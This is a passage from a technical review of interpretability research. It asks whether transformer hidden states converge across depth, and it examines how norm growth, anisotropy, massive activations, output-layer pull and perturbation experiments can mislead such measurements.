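The effect of length on distance can be calculated exactly. Take two states of equal length r with an angle θ between them. The squared distance between them is

d² = r² + r² − 2r² cos θ = 2r² (1 − cos θ)

Since 1 − cos θ equals 2 sin²(θ/2), this simplifies to

d = 2r sin(θ/2)

Suppose that between an early and a late layer, the length of each of two hidden states rises from 10 to 40 while the angle between them falls from 60° to 30°. Their cosine similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.87, so they are closer by that measure. But the Euclidean distance between them grows from 2 · 10 · sin 30° = 10 to 2 · 40 · sin 15° = 20.7, because the fourfold increase in length outweighs the narrower angle. The angle would have to fall to about 14° for the Euclidean distance to stay at 10.

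If the lengths differ, the formula gains a term:

d² = (r₁ − r₂)² + 4 r₁ r₂ sin²(θ/2)

Cosine similarity ignores the first term completely.

Nikolaou et al. and Sarfati et al. reported growing distances, but the angles between vectors could still be narrowing. Pandey et al. used vectors of length one, so their results concern only angles.

### Displacements that fade without contraction

Norm growth also affects experiments that follow a displacement through the layers. Suppose an experimenter shifts a state of length 10 by a vector of length 1, and no later layer responds to the shift. The residual stream then carries the shift forward unchanged, so its perturbation gain is exactly 1 at every layer. But when the state has grown to length 40, the shift has fallen from 10% of the state's length to 2.5%. If the shift is perpendicular to the state, the angle between the displaced and undisplaced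 states falls from 5.7° to 1.4°. A plot of the angle or the percentage looks like a return to the original path, even though the distance between the two states is still 1.

Heimersheim and Turner's growth rate for GPT-2 XL gives a rough estimate of this effect. An unchanged displacement loses about 4% of its relative size per layer, an average logarithmic rate of −0.044. Between layers 5 and 41, it falls to about a fifth of its original relative size. A decline in relative displacement is therefore evidence of contraction only if it is faster than this. Some estimates of Lyapunov exponents correct for norm growth for the same reason.

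This dilution affects the model's output as well as the measured distance. The final normalisation divides the state by its length before the unembedding, so a displacement that has shrunk from 10% to 2.5% of the state usually has a smaller effect on the logits. But the contraction and return claims describe a different mechanism, in which later layers counteract the displacement. Here no layer has done so, and that difference would matter if a later layer could amplify what remained.

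Dilution can also make a depth trajectory appear to settle. An update of length 5, perpendicular to the state, turns a state of length 10 by 27° but a state of length 40 by only 7°. A trajectory approaching a fixed point would also take ever smaller steps, so small steps are consistent with either dilution or convergence. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's update relative to the state dropped sharply near the middle of the network. In the second half, the updates also tended to point along the existing state, which lengthens it without turning it much. The relative updates grew again in the last few layers, which is hard to reconcile with convergence to a fixed point.

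### A common vector raises every cosine

Anisotropy distorts cosine similarity, just as norm growth distorts Euclidean distance. For example, two perpendicular offsets of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0. If we add a vector of length 3 that is perpendicular to both, we get the states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their inner product is 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine similarity rises to 9/10 = 0.9. The distance between them stays √2, because the common vector cancels when we subtract one state from the other.

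For a common vector of length c, the cosine is c²/(c² + 1). If c grows from 1 to 3 over the late layers, the similarity of unrelated states rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This might explain why the states of the ambiguous words drew together in angle while the predictions from them diverged.

Vasilenko's results suggest how large the common part can be. At layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, documents about different agents had an average cosine distance of only 0.026 (a similarity of 0.974). If the documents' own offsets were perpendicular to each other, a common vector about six times as long as each offset would produce this value. Some of that vector reflects the documents' shared format and language, and some probably comes from averaging over all tokens.

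If the offsets have equal lengths and are perpendicular to the common vector, the common vector divides every cosine distance by c² + 1. This shrinks the difference between within-group and between-group distances but leaves their ratio unchanged. A growing common vector could therefore fully explain the shrinking distance between Vasilenko's unrelated Llama documents, but the fall in the ratio needs another explanation. The convergence index of Pandey and colleagues is a difference, so it would fall by a factor of about 2.2 as c went from 1 to 3, which may be one reason it peaked before the last layer.

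### Massive activations

Sometimes a few coordinates with extreme values account for most of the shared direction. Researchers call these values massive activations, commonly defined as values above 100 that are also at least 1,000 times the layer's median. According to earlier studies summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), they occur in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters, and hardly vary with the input. They are also associated with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention despite having little content. Attention weights must add up to one, so when other tokens draw little attention, the remainder tends to go to the first token, the only one that every position can attend to.

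A single such coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between two states. Suppose two states with 4,096 coordinates both have the value 1,000 in one coordinate, while their other 4,095 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and random signs. Their cosine similarity is about 0.996, even though the other coordinates are unrelated.

A study that uses last-token states often avoids this problem, but one that averages over all tokens includes the first token in every average. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and only the first has the coordinate of 1,000. Averaging reduces that coordinate to 20, but it also cancels most of the random values, leaving them with a combined length of about 9. The averages of two unrelated prompts then have a cosine similarity of about 0.83. Real coordinates are not random, so this is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to leave out the first token or to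 report results with and without it.

### The drift toward the first token

Something closer to an attractor seems to appear in Shin, Oh and Oh (2025). *OrthoRank* compares the first token's state with the states of other tokens in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, after the normalisation that precedes attention. The attention sink forms at layer 4 in Llama-2-13B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. Right after that layer, the cosine similarity between the first token and the others drops sharply, then tends to rise with depth. The first token hardly changes direction, so the other tokens move toward it.

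Other tokens' states can approach a nearly fixed direction, as if it were an attractor, without approaching each other. If two states each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a third, the similarity between them must be at least 0.62. If each has a similarity of only 0.3 with the third, the similarity between them could be as low as −0.82. Shin and colleagues observed a growing shared component but found no consistent trend among the other tokens. This drift doesn't support the claim that states with a common meaning converge, because every token takes part in it whatever its meaning.

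The main plots come from one text of 101 tokens, though the appendix covers other models, and tokens up to position 1,000. The normalisation is another complication because it multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. For sink tokens, the states with and without the gain have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6. Srivastava and Kanan found in 16 models that these gains grow and change direction with depth. That pattern was weaker for the normalisation before attention, which *OrthoRank* uses, but some of the drift could still come from the gains rather than the residual stream.

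Alignment with the first token seems to be related to what the model computes. Shin and colleagues saved computation in some layers of Llama-2-13B by updating only a third of the tokens there. Perplexity (lower is better) was 8.74 when they updated the tokens most nearly perpendicular to the first token, 10.83 when they chose tokens at random, and 11.85 when they updated the most aligned tokens. Tokens that already point toward the first token apparently need less further processing, so a correction that removes the drift toward it may discard meaningful information.

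### Corrections and what they can hide

Each of the usual corrections removes one of these distortions, but it can also hide real convergence. The table shows how two possible changes affect the measured distance between two states from a large set with mutually perpendicular offsets. In the first, the layers halve every offset, which is a real contraction. In the second, the offsets stay the same and the common vector doubles.

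| | Before | Offsets halve | Common vector doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of common vector | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Length of each offset | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cosine after subtracting the mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance in standard deviations | same in all | same in all | same in all |

Cosine similarity does not distinguish the two changes, because one set of states is the other multiplied by two. The next layer normalises its input, so it receives almost the same values in both cases. Only the raw distance can be used to detect the contraction, and in a real model norm growth would also affect that distance.

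Subtracting the layer mean is the natural first step. It removes the common vector and leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so it matters only for angles. The mean has to come from many varied prompts. With two states, subtracting their mean always leaves vectors that point in opposite directions, whereas with 30 perpendicular offsets, the error in cosine similarity is only about −0.03. If most of the prompts are about animals, the mean lies near the centre of the animal states, and a tight cluster of them can look spread out. If all prompts approach a single state, subtracting the mean and measuring angles hides this completely, as the second column of the table shows.

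The next step is to standardise by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation across prompts. This stops a few highly variable coordinates from dominating the result. It also cancels any uniform contraction, because the standard deviations shrink along with the distances. Coordinates that barely vary, and may contain mostly noise, get as much weight as the others.

Dropping the dominant coordinates is more selective, but it requires choosing which ones and how many. McClendon and colleagues found that the dominant coordinates differ between training runs, with no overlap among the top three in three runs of Pythia-410m, so a list made for one model cannot be reused for another. The number to drop also varies. In their own 51-million-parameter model, removing the largest coordinate changed the size of the first-token state by only about 5%, because many others were nearly as large.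 In Pythia-410m, a few coordinates are about 17 times larger than the next largest. Since massive activations influence attention, dropping them also excludes part of what the model uses.

Measuring the angle between hidden states removes the effect of vector length. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) chose angles for vision transformers in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* because steadily growing norms rule out convergence in Euclidean distance. However, dilution then counts as convergence, and real convergence in length goes undetected.

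The within-to-between ratio is fairly robust to both norm growth and a common vector, but it does not detect uniform contraction, and a change in it can come from either the within-group or the between-group distances. McClendon and colleagues had this last problem with the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median coordinate. That ratio kept rising during training even after the largest coordinate had begun to shrink, because the median was falling faster. Publishing both parts of the ratio solves this problem.

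The last step is to repeat the measurement where the claimed effect should be absent. Random pairs of prompts, like those in the paraphrase experiment, show how much of a rise in similarity is common to all states. If random pairs also become more similar, however, subtracting their similarity may remove a real convergence shared by all states.

Hidden states can seem to converge even in an untrained model. Csordás and colleagues note that before training, all attention and feed-forward outputs have the same expected length. If each update is also perpendicular to the current state, and the embedding is as long as each update, the cosine similarity between successive states is 0.71 at the first update, 0.96 at the eleventh and 0.98 at the thirty-first. The states seem to settle even though the updates are random and do not shrink. Jacobs and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained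 networks with a few reused layers to reproduce the hidden states of vision transformers. These networks matched untrained transformers better than trained ones, so a close match does not prove that the dynamics were learned.

The untrained baseline has limits too. Trained and untrained models differ in norm growth, so a difference between them may still be a difference in vector length. If the architecture alone makes layers contract, that contraction is real, but the comparison cancels it because it only tests for effects of training.

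### Low-rank keys with and without shuffling

*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) shows how much a null baseline can change a result. The study concerns attention keys, the vectors that attention compares with the current token's query to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. Each key is a linear function of a normalised hidden state. Using 150 passages of 128 tokens and nine models, Balasubramanian measured the share of the variation among a passage's keys that the eight most important directions capture, averaged over layers. A share of 1 would mean that eight dimensions capture all the variation.

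One baseline replaced the keys with random Gaussian vectors of the same mean and variance. The other shuffled the token positions within each passage to keep the overall distribution of the keys but destroy the structure that depends on word order.

| Model | Real keys | Shuffled | Gaussian | Real minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.294 | 0.066 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.783 | 0.636 | 0.294 | 0.147 |
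| Pythia 1B | 0.572 | 0.370 | 0.160 | 0.202 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.733 | 0.554 | 0.212 | 0.179 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.753 | 0.539 | 0.262 | 0.214 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.260 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.737 | 0.415 | 0.294 | 0.322 |

Pythia 160M has the highest raw score of all the models, 0.885, but the least order-dependent structure. Its score is still 0.819 after the tokens are shuffled, so only 0.066 depends on their order. With only the Gaussian baseline for comparison, nearly all of its 0.59 excess would have counted as evidence of collapse. The larger models have lower raw scores, but shuffling lowers them more. The drop is 0.322 in GPT-2 XL, though it does not increase steadily with size in the Pythia family.

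Raw scores from different models are hard to compare because the baseline in the Gaussian column depends on key size. It is 0.294 for keys with 64 dimensions and 0.160 for keys with 256, because eight directions capture less of a larger space. Some of the difference between Pythia 1B and its neighbours therefore comes from key size.

The paper does not make clear how the shuffling works. Reordering the keys after the model has computed them would leave the set of distances between them unchanged. Balasubramanian makes this point about graph networks and uses a different control there. The shuffle presumably happens before the model computes the keys, but then each token has a different context, so the distribution of the keys is no longer exactly the same. The 0.066 and 0.322 may therefore mix the effect of word order with the effect of feeding the model scrambled text.

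Low rank is also a different property from contraction. Points spread over a plane in a 64-dimensional space get a perfect score on this measure, however far apart they are. The scores are also averages over all layers, so they can't be used to compare late layers with early ones.

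## What the output layer demands of states that predict the same token

The model has to turn its final hidden states into scores for the next token, which is a reason for those states to draw together in the last layers. It computes these scores, called logits, as W_U · norm(h), where h is the last hidden state and the unembedding matrix W_U has one row for each token. If two prompts produce the same output, this formula limits how much their final states can differ. The limit is strict if the prompts give every token the same probability, and very loose if they share only the most likely token.

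### Identical outputs require identical states

Suppose that two inputs give exactly the same probabilities for every token, and let n and n′ be their normalised final states. The softmax function gives equal probabilities only if the two sets of logits differ by a single constant c, added to every logit. Therefore

W_U · (n − n′) = c · (1, 1, …, 1)

The left side is a linear combination of the columns of W_U. If no such combination equals the all-ones vector, c must be zero. If W_U also has full column rank, meaning that none of its columns is a linear combination of the others, it maps only the zero vector to zero, so n = n′.

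Full column rank is a mild condition because W_U has far more rows than columns (about 128,000 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Under this condition, prompts with identical output distributions must have the same final hidden state, except for its length, which the normalisation removes. The proof uses no property of the earlier layers, so this convergence is not evidence of an attractor.

Different prompts rarely give exactly equal outputs, and the argument is weaker for nearly equal ones. Centering each column of W_U to have mean zero leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let σ be the smallest singular value of the centered matrix, which is the smallest factor by which it scales the length of any vector. If the logits computed with this matrix differ by a vector of length ε, n and n′ can be up to ε/σ apart, so when σ is small, nearly identical outputs can come from quite different states.

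### The top token alone fixes little

Studies usually group prompts by a single predicted token, not by the whole distribution. An example with a three-token vocabulary shows how much the hidden states in a group can still differ. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.1), leaving normalisation aside for now.

| State | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, −3, 0 | 0.950, 0.002, 0.047 |
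| (3, 2) | 3, −3, 0.2 | 0.940, 0.002, 0.057 |
| (3, 20) | 3, −3, 2 | 0.730, 0.002, 0.268 |

The top two states are 2 apart, yet the probability of the leading token differs by only 0.01 between them. This W_U meets both conditions of the proof, so the distributions must differ, but they differ very little. The leading token stays the same until the second coordinate passes 30.

Normalisation hardly changes this. If all states have the same length, the first token is the top prediction for every direction from −90° to about 84°, nearly half the circle, so two states can point in almost opposite directions and still predict the same token. If states with the same top token form a tight cluster, decoding alone does not explain the clustering.

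### How training pulls states toward a token's row

Training is the more likely cause. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is y, the change in the normalised state that reduces the loss fastest points along

w_y − Σ p_c · w_c

where w_c is the unembedding row of token c and p_c its current probability. The state moves toward the row of the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all rows. The pull fades as p_y approaches 1.

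At the state (3, 2), with the first token as the target, this vector is about (0.062, −0.006). It points almost entirely along the first axis and barely reduces the second coordinate, the only one in which (3, 2) differs from (3, 0). Training changes the weights and not the states themselves, so the vector shows only the direction in which a training step tends to move the state.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) consider an idealised case where states have length one and the unembedding rows form a fixed, symmetric set. They prove that the loss for each context then has a single minimum, where the state points exactly along the row of its target token. All contexts with the same target therefore share one final state.

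Researchers call this outcome neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues described it in 2020 in image classifiers that they kept training long after the training errors had disappeared. The final states of each class converge to the class mean, and the class means spread out until they have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. Each mean also lines up with the output row for its class, and the classifier comes to pick the class with the nearest mean.

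Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list the usual conditions for neural collapse: few classes compared with the dimension of the states, equally common classes, unambiguous labels, and training to nearly zero loss. Language modelling meets none of them. In the synthetic children's stories they used as training data, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The same context therefore has several targets, and no final state can give each of them a probability near 1.

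Researchers trained 230 small models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, and grouped the final states by the actual next token. With larger models and more training, the variation within each group fell relative to the distance between groups, and the token whose group mean was nearest to a state more often matched the model's prediction. But the group means did not come to align with the unembedding rows, so only part of neural collapse appeared.

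Wu and Papyan's measure of variation also exaggerates the effect. It divides the variance within groups by the fourth power of the distance between group means, whereas the standard version uses the square. If every state doubles in length, the measure falls to a quarter of its value even though no group has become tighter relative to the distance between means. They report that the group means got longer with width and training, which probably accounts for some of the fall in the measure.

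### States grouped by next token in larger models

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, dropped that measure because it had created a false trend across two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of the paper. The new version uses shares of variance, which do not depend on vector length. For 14 models, Abrahao grouped the states one layer before the last by the token that came next in Wikipedia text. Clustering the group means gave ten broad categories of tokens.

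The table gives results for six of the models. The last column, calculated from the published shares, is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between two states with the same next token, divided by the typical distance between any two states.

| Model | Variance within one next token | Between tokens of a category | Between categories | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.905 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.95 |
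| GPT-2 XL | 0.688 | 0.036 | 0.276 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.825 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.885 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.798 | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.847 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.92 |

In 13 of the 14 models, the hidden states of two contexts with the same next token were only about 4% to 11% closer than those of two arbitrary contexts. The exception is GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case because its group means lie almost on one line. States that share a next token are far from collapsing to a single point, and larger models are not consistently closer to such a collapse.

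However, Abrahao grouped the states by the actual next token, which the model often does not predict. A context followed by "moon" counts as a "moon" context even if the model predicted "planet". Groups based on the predicted token would probably be tighter, and groups based on the whole predicted distribution tighter still. The variance also gives most weight to the largest coordinates, which may have little to do with the next token.

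Training creates some of this grouping, since untrained networks have about a tenth as much category structure. But the grouping doesn't tighten steadily as predictions improve, so better prediction evidently doesn't require ever tighter groups. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 0.15 to 0.21 within the first thousand training steps and fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 by mid-training. It then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes.

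Abrahao also proves that some spread is unavoidable. Suppose that a category contains two tokens, a and b, and that the context determines which of them fits. The states have to vary along the direction w_a − w_b, because otherwise the gap between the two logits would be the same in every context. The theorem gives a lower limit on the spread:

D ≥ 16 · q(1 − q) · I / R²

D is the mean squared distance of the category's states from their average, and q is the average probability of a when the choice is between a and b. I is the information the context gives about that choice, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and R is an upper limit on the length of w_a − w_b. With q = 0.5, I = 0.5 and R = 1, D must be at least 2. Abrahao found that a closely related inequality, for the variance of the gap between the logits, held for all 286 pairs of tokens tested, but the median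 variance was 21 times the minimum the inequality allows.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It concerns states that lead to different choices within a category, so it does not rule out that states with the same output distribution coincide. It also does not explain why states with the same next token vary so much. They may vary partly because contexts with the same next token often differ in their other likely continuations, and different distributions require different final states.

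### When the prediction becomes readable

If the output layer is what draws states together, the effect should be strongest where states already encode the prediction. To find out where that is, researchers decode intermediate states into token probabilities. The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step to the state after layer l:

softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about GPT-2. In the largest version of the model, which has 48 layers, the probabilities decoded from each layer approached the final ones gradually and were often close to them well before the last layer. In one exception, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the correct prediction, "plasma", appeared only in the last few layers.

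The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that this often fails. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, for example, the lens frequently returned the input token as its top prediction in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens therefore adds a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l for each layer:

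softmax(W_U · norm(A_l · h(l) + b_l))

Training A_l and b_l to match the model's final probabilities brought the decoded predictions closer to the final output at every layer, and the predictions approached that output smoothly with depth.

This smooth approach is a change in decoded probabilities, though it can look like a state falling into an attractor. The matrix A_l can shrink differences that do not matter for the prediction, so two prompts can have nearly the same tuned-lens prediction at layer 20 while their hidden states are far apart. Belrose and colleagues also found that the covariance of the states, which describes how they spread in different directions, drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one, when the prediction is almost complete.

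Predictions don't always improve with depth. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied a tuned lens to a 12-layer model on about 205,000 tokens. The top prediction was correct for 9% of tokens after the first layer, 19% after the seventh and 39% after the last. But it was correct after at least one layer for 47% of tokens, so later layers must have replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one for about 8%.

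In the early layers, most prompts decode to the same few tokens, and their decoded outputs become more different with depth. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that more than 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of its final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. Predictions of function words and punctuation settled earlier than those of nouns and verbs.

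Gupta and colleagues also took a state from a question about sentiment, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and transplanted it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D after a transplant in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one in the later layers. The later layers did not bring the transplanted state back to an answer that fitted the new prompt, although replacing the whole state is a very large displacement.

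In many newer models, predictions settle late. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines a token's settling layer as the first layer from which the top prediction stays the same through the final layer. In five of six models, more than half of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was 33% in Llama 3.1 8B and 85% in gpt-oss-20B. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) also reports that newer models leave less room for stopping before the last layer.

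The depth at which a prediction becomes readable depends on the decoder, however. In an example from *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), OLMo3-7B's final prediction was readable from layer 24 of 32 with the logit lens. It was readable from layer 20 with the Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of a layer's state on the final state, and from layer 16 with the paper's own method. That method passes the state through the later layers, so it partly measures what those layers compute.

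### The switch to output in the last layers

Before the last few layers, states often encode more about the topic or task than about the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, gives an example. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. In the middle layers, the lens returned words that were not part of the answer, such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". In the last few layers, it switched to the next token.

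If this pattern is general, two prompts with the same topic but different next words could be close in the middle layers, where several studies found topic clusters, and separate again near the output. *TokDrift* (2025) found something similar for computer code. It compared hidden states before and after rewriting code so that it split into different tokens. The states of the two versions were generally most similar in the middle layers and became less similar at the output layer.

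Late layers may also remove information that is not needed for the output. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), a summary of work by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, describes a final stage that suppresses irrelevant features and adjusts the model's confidence. Suppressing a feature reduces the differences between states along its direction. This could be real contraction, but only in directions irrelevant to the prediction, and it would follow from the training objective.

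Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, report a large change in geometry at the end of the stack. They measured how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. The six distances among any four tokens can be split into three pairs and each pair summed. In a tree, the two largest sums are equal. δ is half the difference between these two sums, and δ_rel is δ divided by the largest distance in the set, so lower values mean a more tree-like pattern.

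In Qwen2.5-7B, the median δ_rel was about 0.995 in the middle layers for all four sets of prompts, and between 0.549 and 0.676 at the final layer. All ten models had a lower value at the final layer than in the middle layers on every set of prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the final layers compress the states toward what next-token prediction needs, but they say their measurements do not identify the cause.

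The published values are not possible under the published formula. By the triangle inequality, the largest of the three sums is at most twice the middle one, so δ_rel cannot exceed 0.5 for any distances. For Euclidean distances, which the study used, the maximum is about 0.29, reached by the corners of a square. Some authors double δ, but that raises the maximum only to 0.59, well below the published 0.995. Something seems to change in the last layers, but it isn't clear what the numbers measure.

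Even a correct δ_rel would provide little evidence about convergence. Like the within-to-between ratio, it does not detect uniform contraction. Four equidistant points have a δ_rel of zero, so token states that become equally unrelated would also count as more tree-like. And the atlas compares tokens within one prompt, whereas the convergence claim is about different prompts that share an output.

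### Separating readout pull from a wider attractor

The output layer and a wider attractor can both bring same-token states together. If the output layer is the cause, the states should agree mainly in the directions that the unembedding reads strongly, whereas a wider attractor should make them agree in other directions too. To test this, one could find the strongly read directions from the singular vectors of W_U, remove them from every state and recalculate the within-to-between ratio at each layer. If the ratio rises to nearly one, the clustering was mostly in the removed directions. If it stays low, the states share more than their output requires.

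In the three-token example, removing the first axis leaves (3, 0) and (3, 2) as far apart as before, but makes them indistinguishable from (−3, 0) and (−3, 2), respectively, which predict the second token. In a real model, the separation is less clean because every direction affects the logits at least slightly when W_U has full column rank. The test would have to vary the number of directions removed and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random directions. Pandey and colleagues, Vasilenko, and Osman and colleagues do not report their distances with these directions removed, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations in this way.

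Another approach is to compare pairs of prompts that share a next token but not a topic with pairs that share a topic but not a next token. If the output layer is responsible, the hidden states within each same-token pair should move closer together in the last layers, while those within each same-topic pair should move apart. Prompts on the same topic also tend to have similar alternative tokens, so the comparison should control for the similarity of the full output distributions, not just the top token.

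Zhao and colleagues came close to making this comparison, using artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input combined a random identification number with a shade and a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle", and the target was one of eight tokens, such as "red circle". Red circles and red squares had different targets, so the output layer did not require their final states to be close. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or shape nevertheless had similar final states. By the end, the final states of the larger models were grouped mostly by target token.

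The grouping by target was generally strongest in the layers nearest the output. Similarity by colour or shape could persist in earlier and middle layers, and in two versions that were more like natural language, the upper layers showed both kinds of grouping. This supports the view that the output layer is the main cause of same-token convergence, at least in very small models. However, every input in these languages has exactly one correct next token. Natural text often allows several, so the pull toward a single row should be weaker there.

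If states with the same eventual output converge well before any lens can read that output, the demands of the final step are a less likely cause. This test depends on the lens's accuracy, and estimates of the depth at which the output becomes readable can differ by eight layers, as they did in OLMo3-7B. A linear lens also works by finding a direction that same-token states share, so a successful reading almost guarantees some convergence along that direction. Early convergence in other directions would be more informative. The tuned-lens experiments of Belrose and colleagues track predictions, not distances between states from different prompts, so they do not show whether the states converge before the output becomes readable.

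## Perturbation experiments: does a displaced state return?

A researcher can run the same prompt twice, add a displacement to one hidden state in the second run, and measure the gap between the two runs after each later layer. Because the prompt and weights are identical, any change in the gap is the later layers' response to the displacement. This tests the return claim directly and, with very small displacements, also tests the contraction claim. Comparing the hidden states of different prompts can show that they end up close together, but not how the late layers would change a displaced state.

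A layer's perturbation gain is the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed hidden states after the layer, divided by the distance before it. Gains multiply from layer to layer, so ten layers with a gain of 1.1 enlarge a displacement 2.6-fold, and ten with a gain of 0.9 reduce it to 35% of its original size.

Studies use "recovery" for three different results: the hidden state returns to its unperturbed path, only its direction does, or the output stays the same. The direction can recover even while the displacement grows, because norm growth narrows the angle between the perturbed and unperturbed states. The output can stay the same if the two states differ mainly in directions that have little effect on the logits after unembedding.

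### Moving states to points on a grid

Fernando and Guitchounts made the most literal test of return. They pooled the last-token states of Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 WikiText passages and all depths, and found the two directions along which these states vary most (the first two principal components, v₁ and v₂). Then they ran a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", and replaced the state entering a chosen layer with a point in the plane of those two directions:

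x = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

Here μ is the average of all the pooled states, and z₁ and z₂ run over a grid, typically 10 by 10. For each point, they drew an arrow summarising the next 12 recorded states, which cover about six layers. They call this "teleporting" the state.

They later described the experiment again in a short conference version, and the two accounts disagree about most layers:

| Layer of the replacement | Paper of February 2025 | Conference version |
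|---|---|---|
| 0 | Highly variable, often ending far from the undisplaced path | Pull toward the initial state |
| 7 | Robust recovery | Pull toward the initial state |
| 15 and 23 | Robust recovery | Systematic flow, but not toward the original position |
| 31 | Even more variable than layer 0 | Systematic flow, but not toward the original position |

Only layer 7 recovers in both versions. Both place the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which is hard to reconcile with the robust recovery that the February paper reports at layer 23 of 32. Neither version gives the errors as numbers, and the conference version calls the result preliminary. The experiment therefore provides one report of recovery in late layers, and the same authors later described that result differently.

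Even at layer 7, the plot shows very little of the state. Every grid point has the same values in the 4,094 dimensions outside the plane, averaged over all passages and depths. Replacing a state with any grid point, even the nearest one, therefore deletes nearly everything specific to the prompt. A state could return to its old position in the plane and still be far from its original path in the other dimensions.

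With only one prompt, we also can't distinguish a return to that prompt's own path from a drift toward the path all prompts share. Fernando and Guitchounts expected states to return to the mean trajectory. Replacing the states of several prompts with the same grid point and checking whether they separate again would have helped settle this.

The result at layer 31 may be poor simply because almost no layers are left to correct the displaced state. At most three recorded states follow the replacement there, compared with 12 after layers 7, 15 and 23. Fernando and Guitchounts add that teleporting may not reflect how a model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest injecting noise or swapping in states from other inputs.

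### Recovery of direction

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used a gentler displacement in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They added a multiple of a "concept vector" to the hidden states of a sentence. One such vector was the average state for sentences about betrayal minus the average for contrasting sentences. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the displaced and undisplaced states rose back toward 1, and the projection of their difference onto the concept vector decayed roughly exponentially.

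Norm growth alone could account for some of the recovery in cosine similarity. It can't explain the falling projection, which is an absolute length. But the projection also falls if the displacement turns into other directions, and *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) gives an example. An edit made directly at layer 1 was 2.51% of the state's length. When the experimenters made the same edit one layer earlier, the displacement at layer 1 was slightly larger, at 2.84%, but only about 24% of the targeted component remained. The cosine similarity between the two displacements was 0.18. Tracking only the original component would have made it look as if three quarters of the displacement had disappeared.

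In GPT-OSS, edits made one and two layers before layer 10 measured 3.0% and 3.5% of the state's length when they reached that layer, compared with 2.5% for an edit made directly at layer 10. The earlier edits had also changed direction, though less sharply.

Hahami and colleagues also found that a displacement can have lasting effects elsewhere in the prompt. They injected a concept vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence had received it. At the last token, the logit lens gave the right answer 28% of the time at layer 4, close to the 20% expected by chance, and 72% of the time by layer 20. Attention had carried information about the displacement to a position where nothing was injected. The run as a whole would therefore have remained displaced even if the injected sentence's states had fully recovered.

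*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports a cleaner recovery, but of a narrower quantity, in diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually denoising a whole passage. Small trained models called probes estimated from the hidden states how far the denoising had progressed. The experimenters shifted the states at layer 6 to change that estimate. By the final blocks, the estimate had almost returned to its normal value, except at certain denoising steps. The probes capture only one property of the state, so the rest of the displacement could have persisted. Jacobs and colleagues describe a similar self-correction in vision transformers, again measured by direction.

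### Stable regions and plateaus

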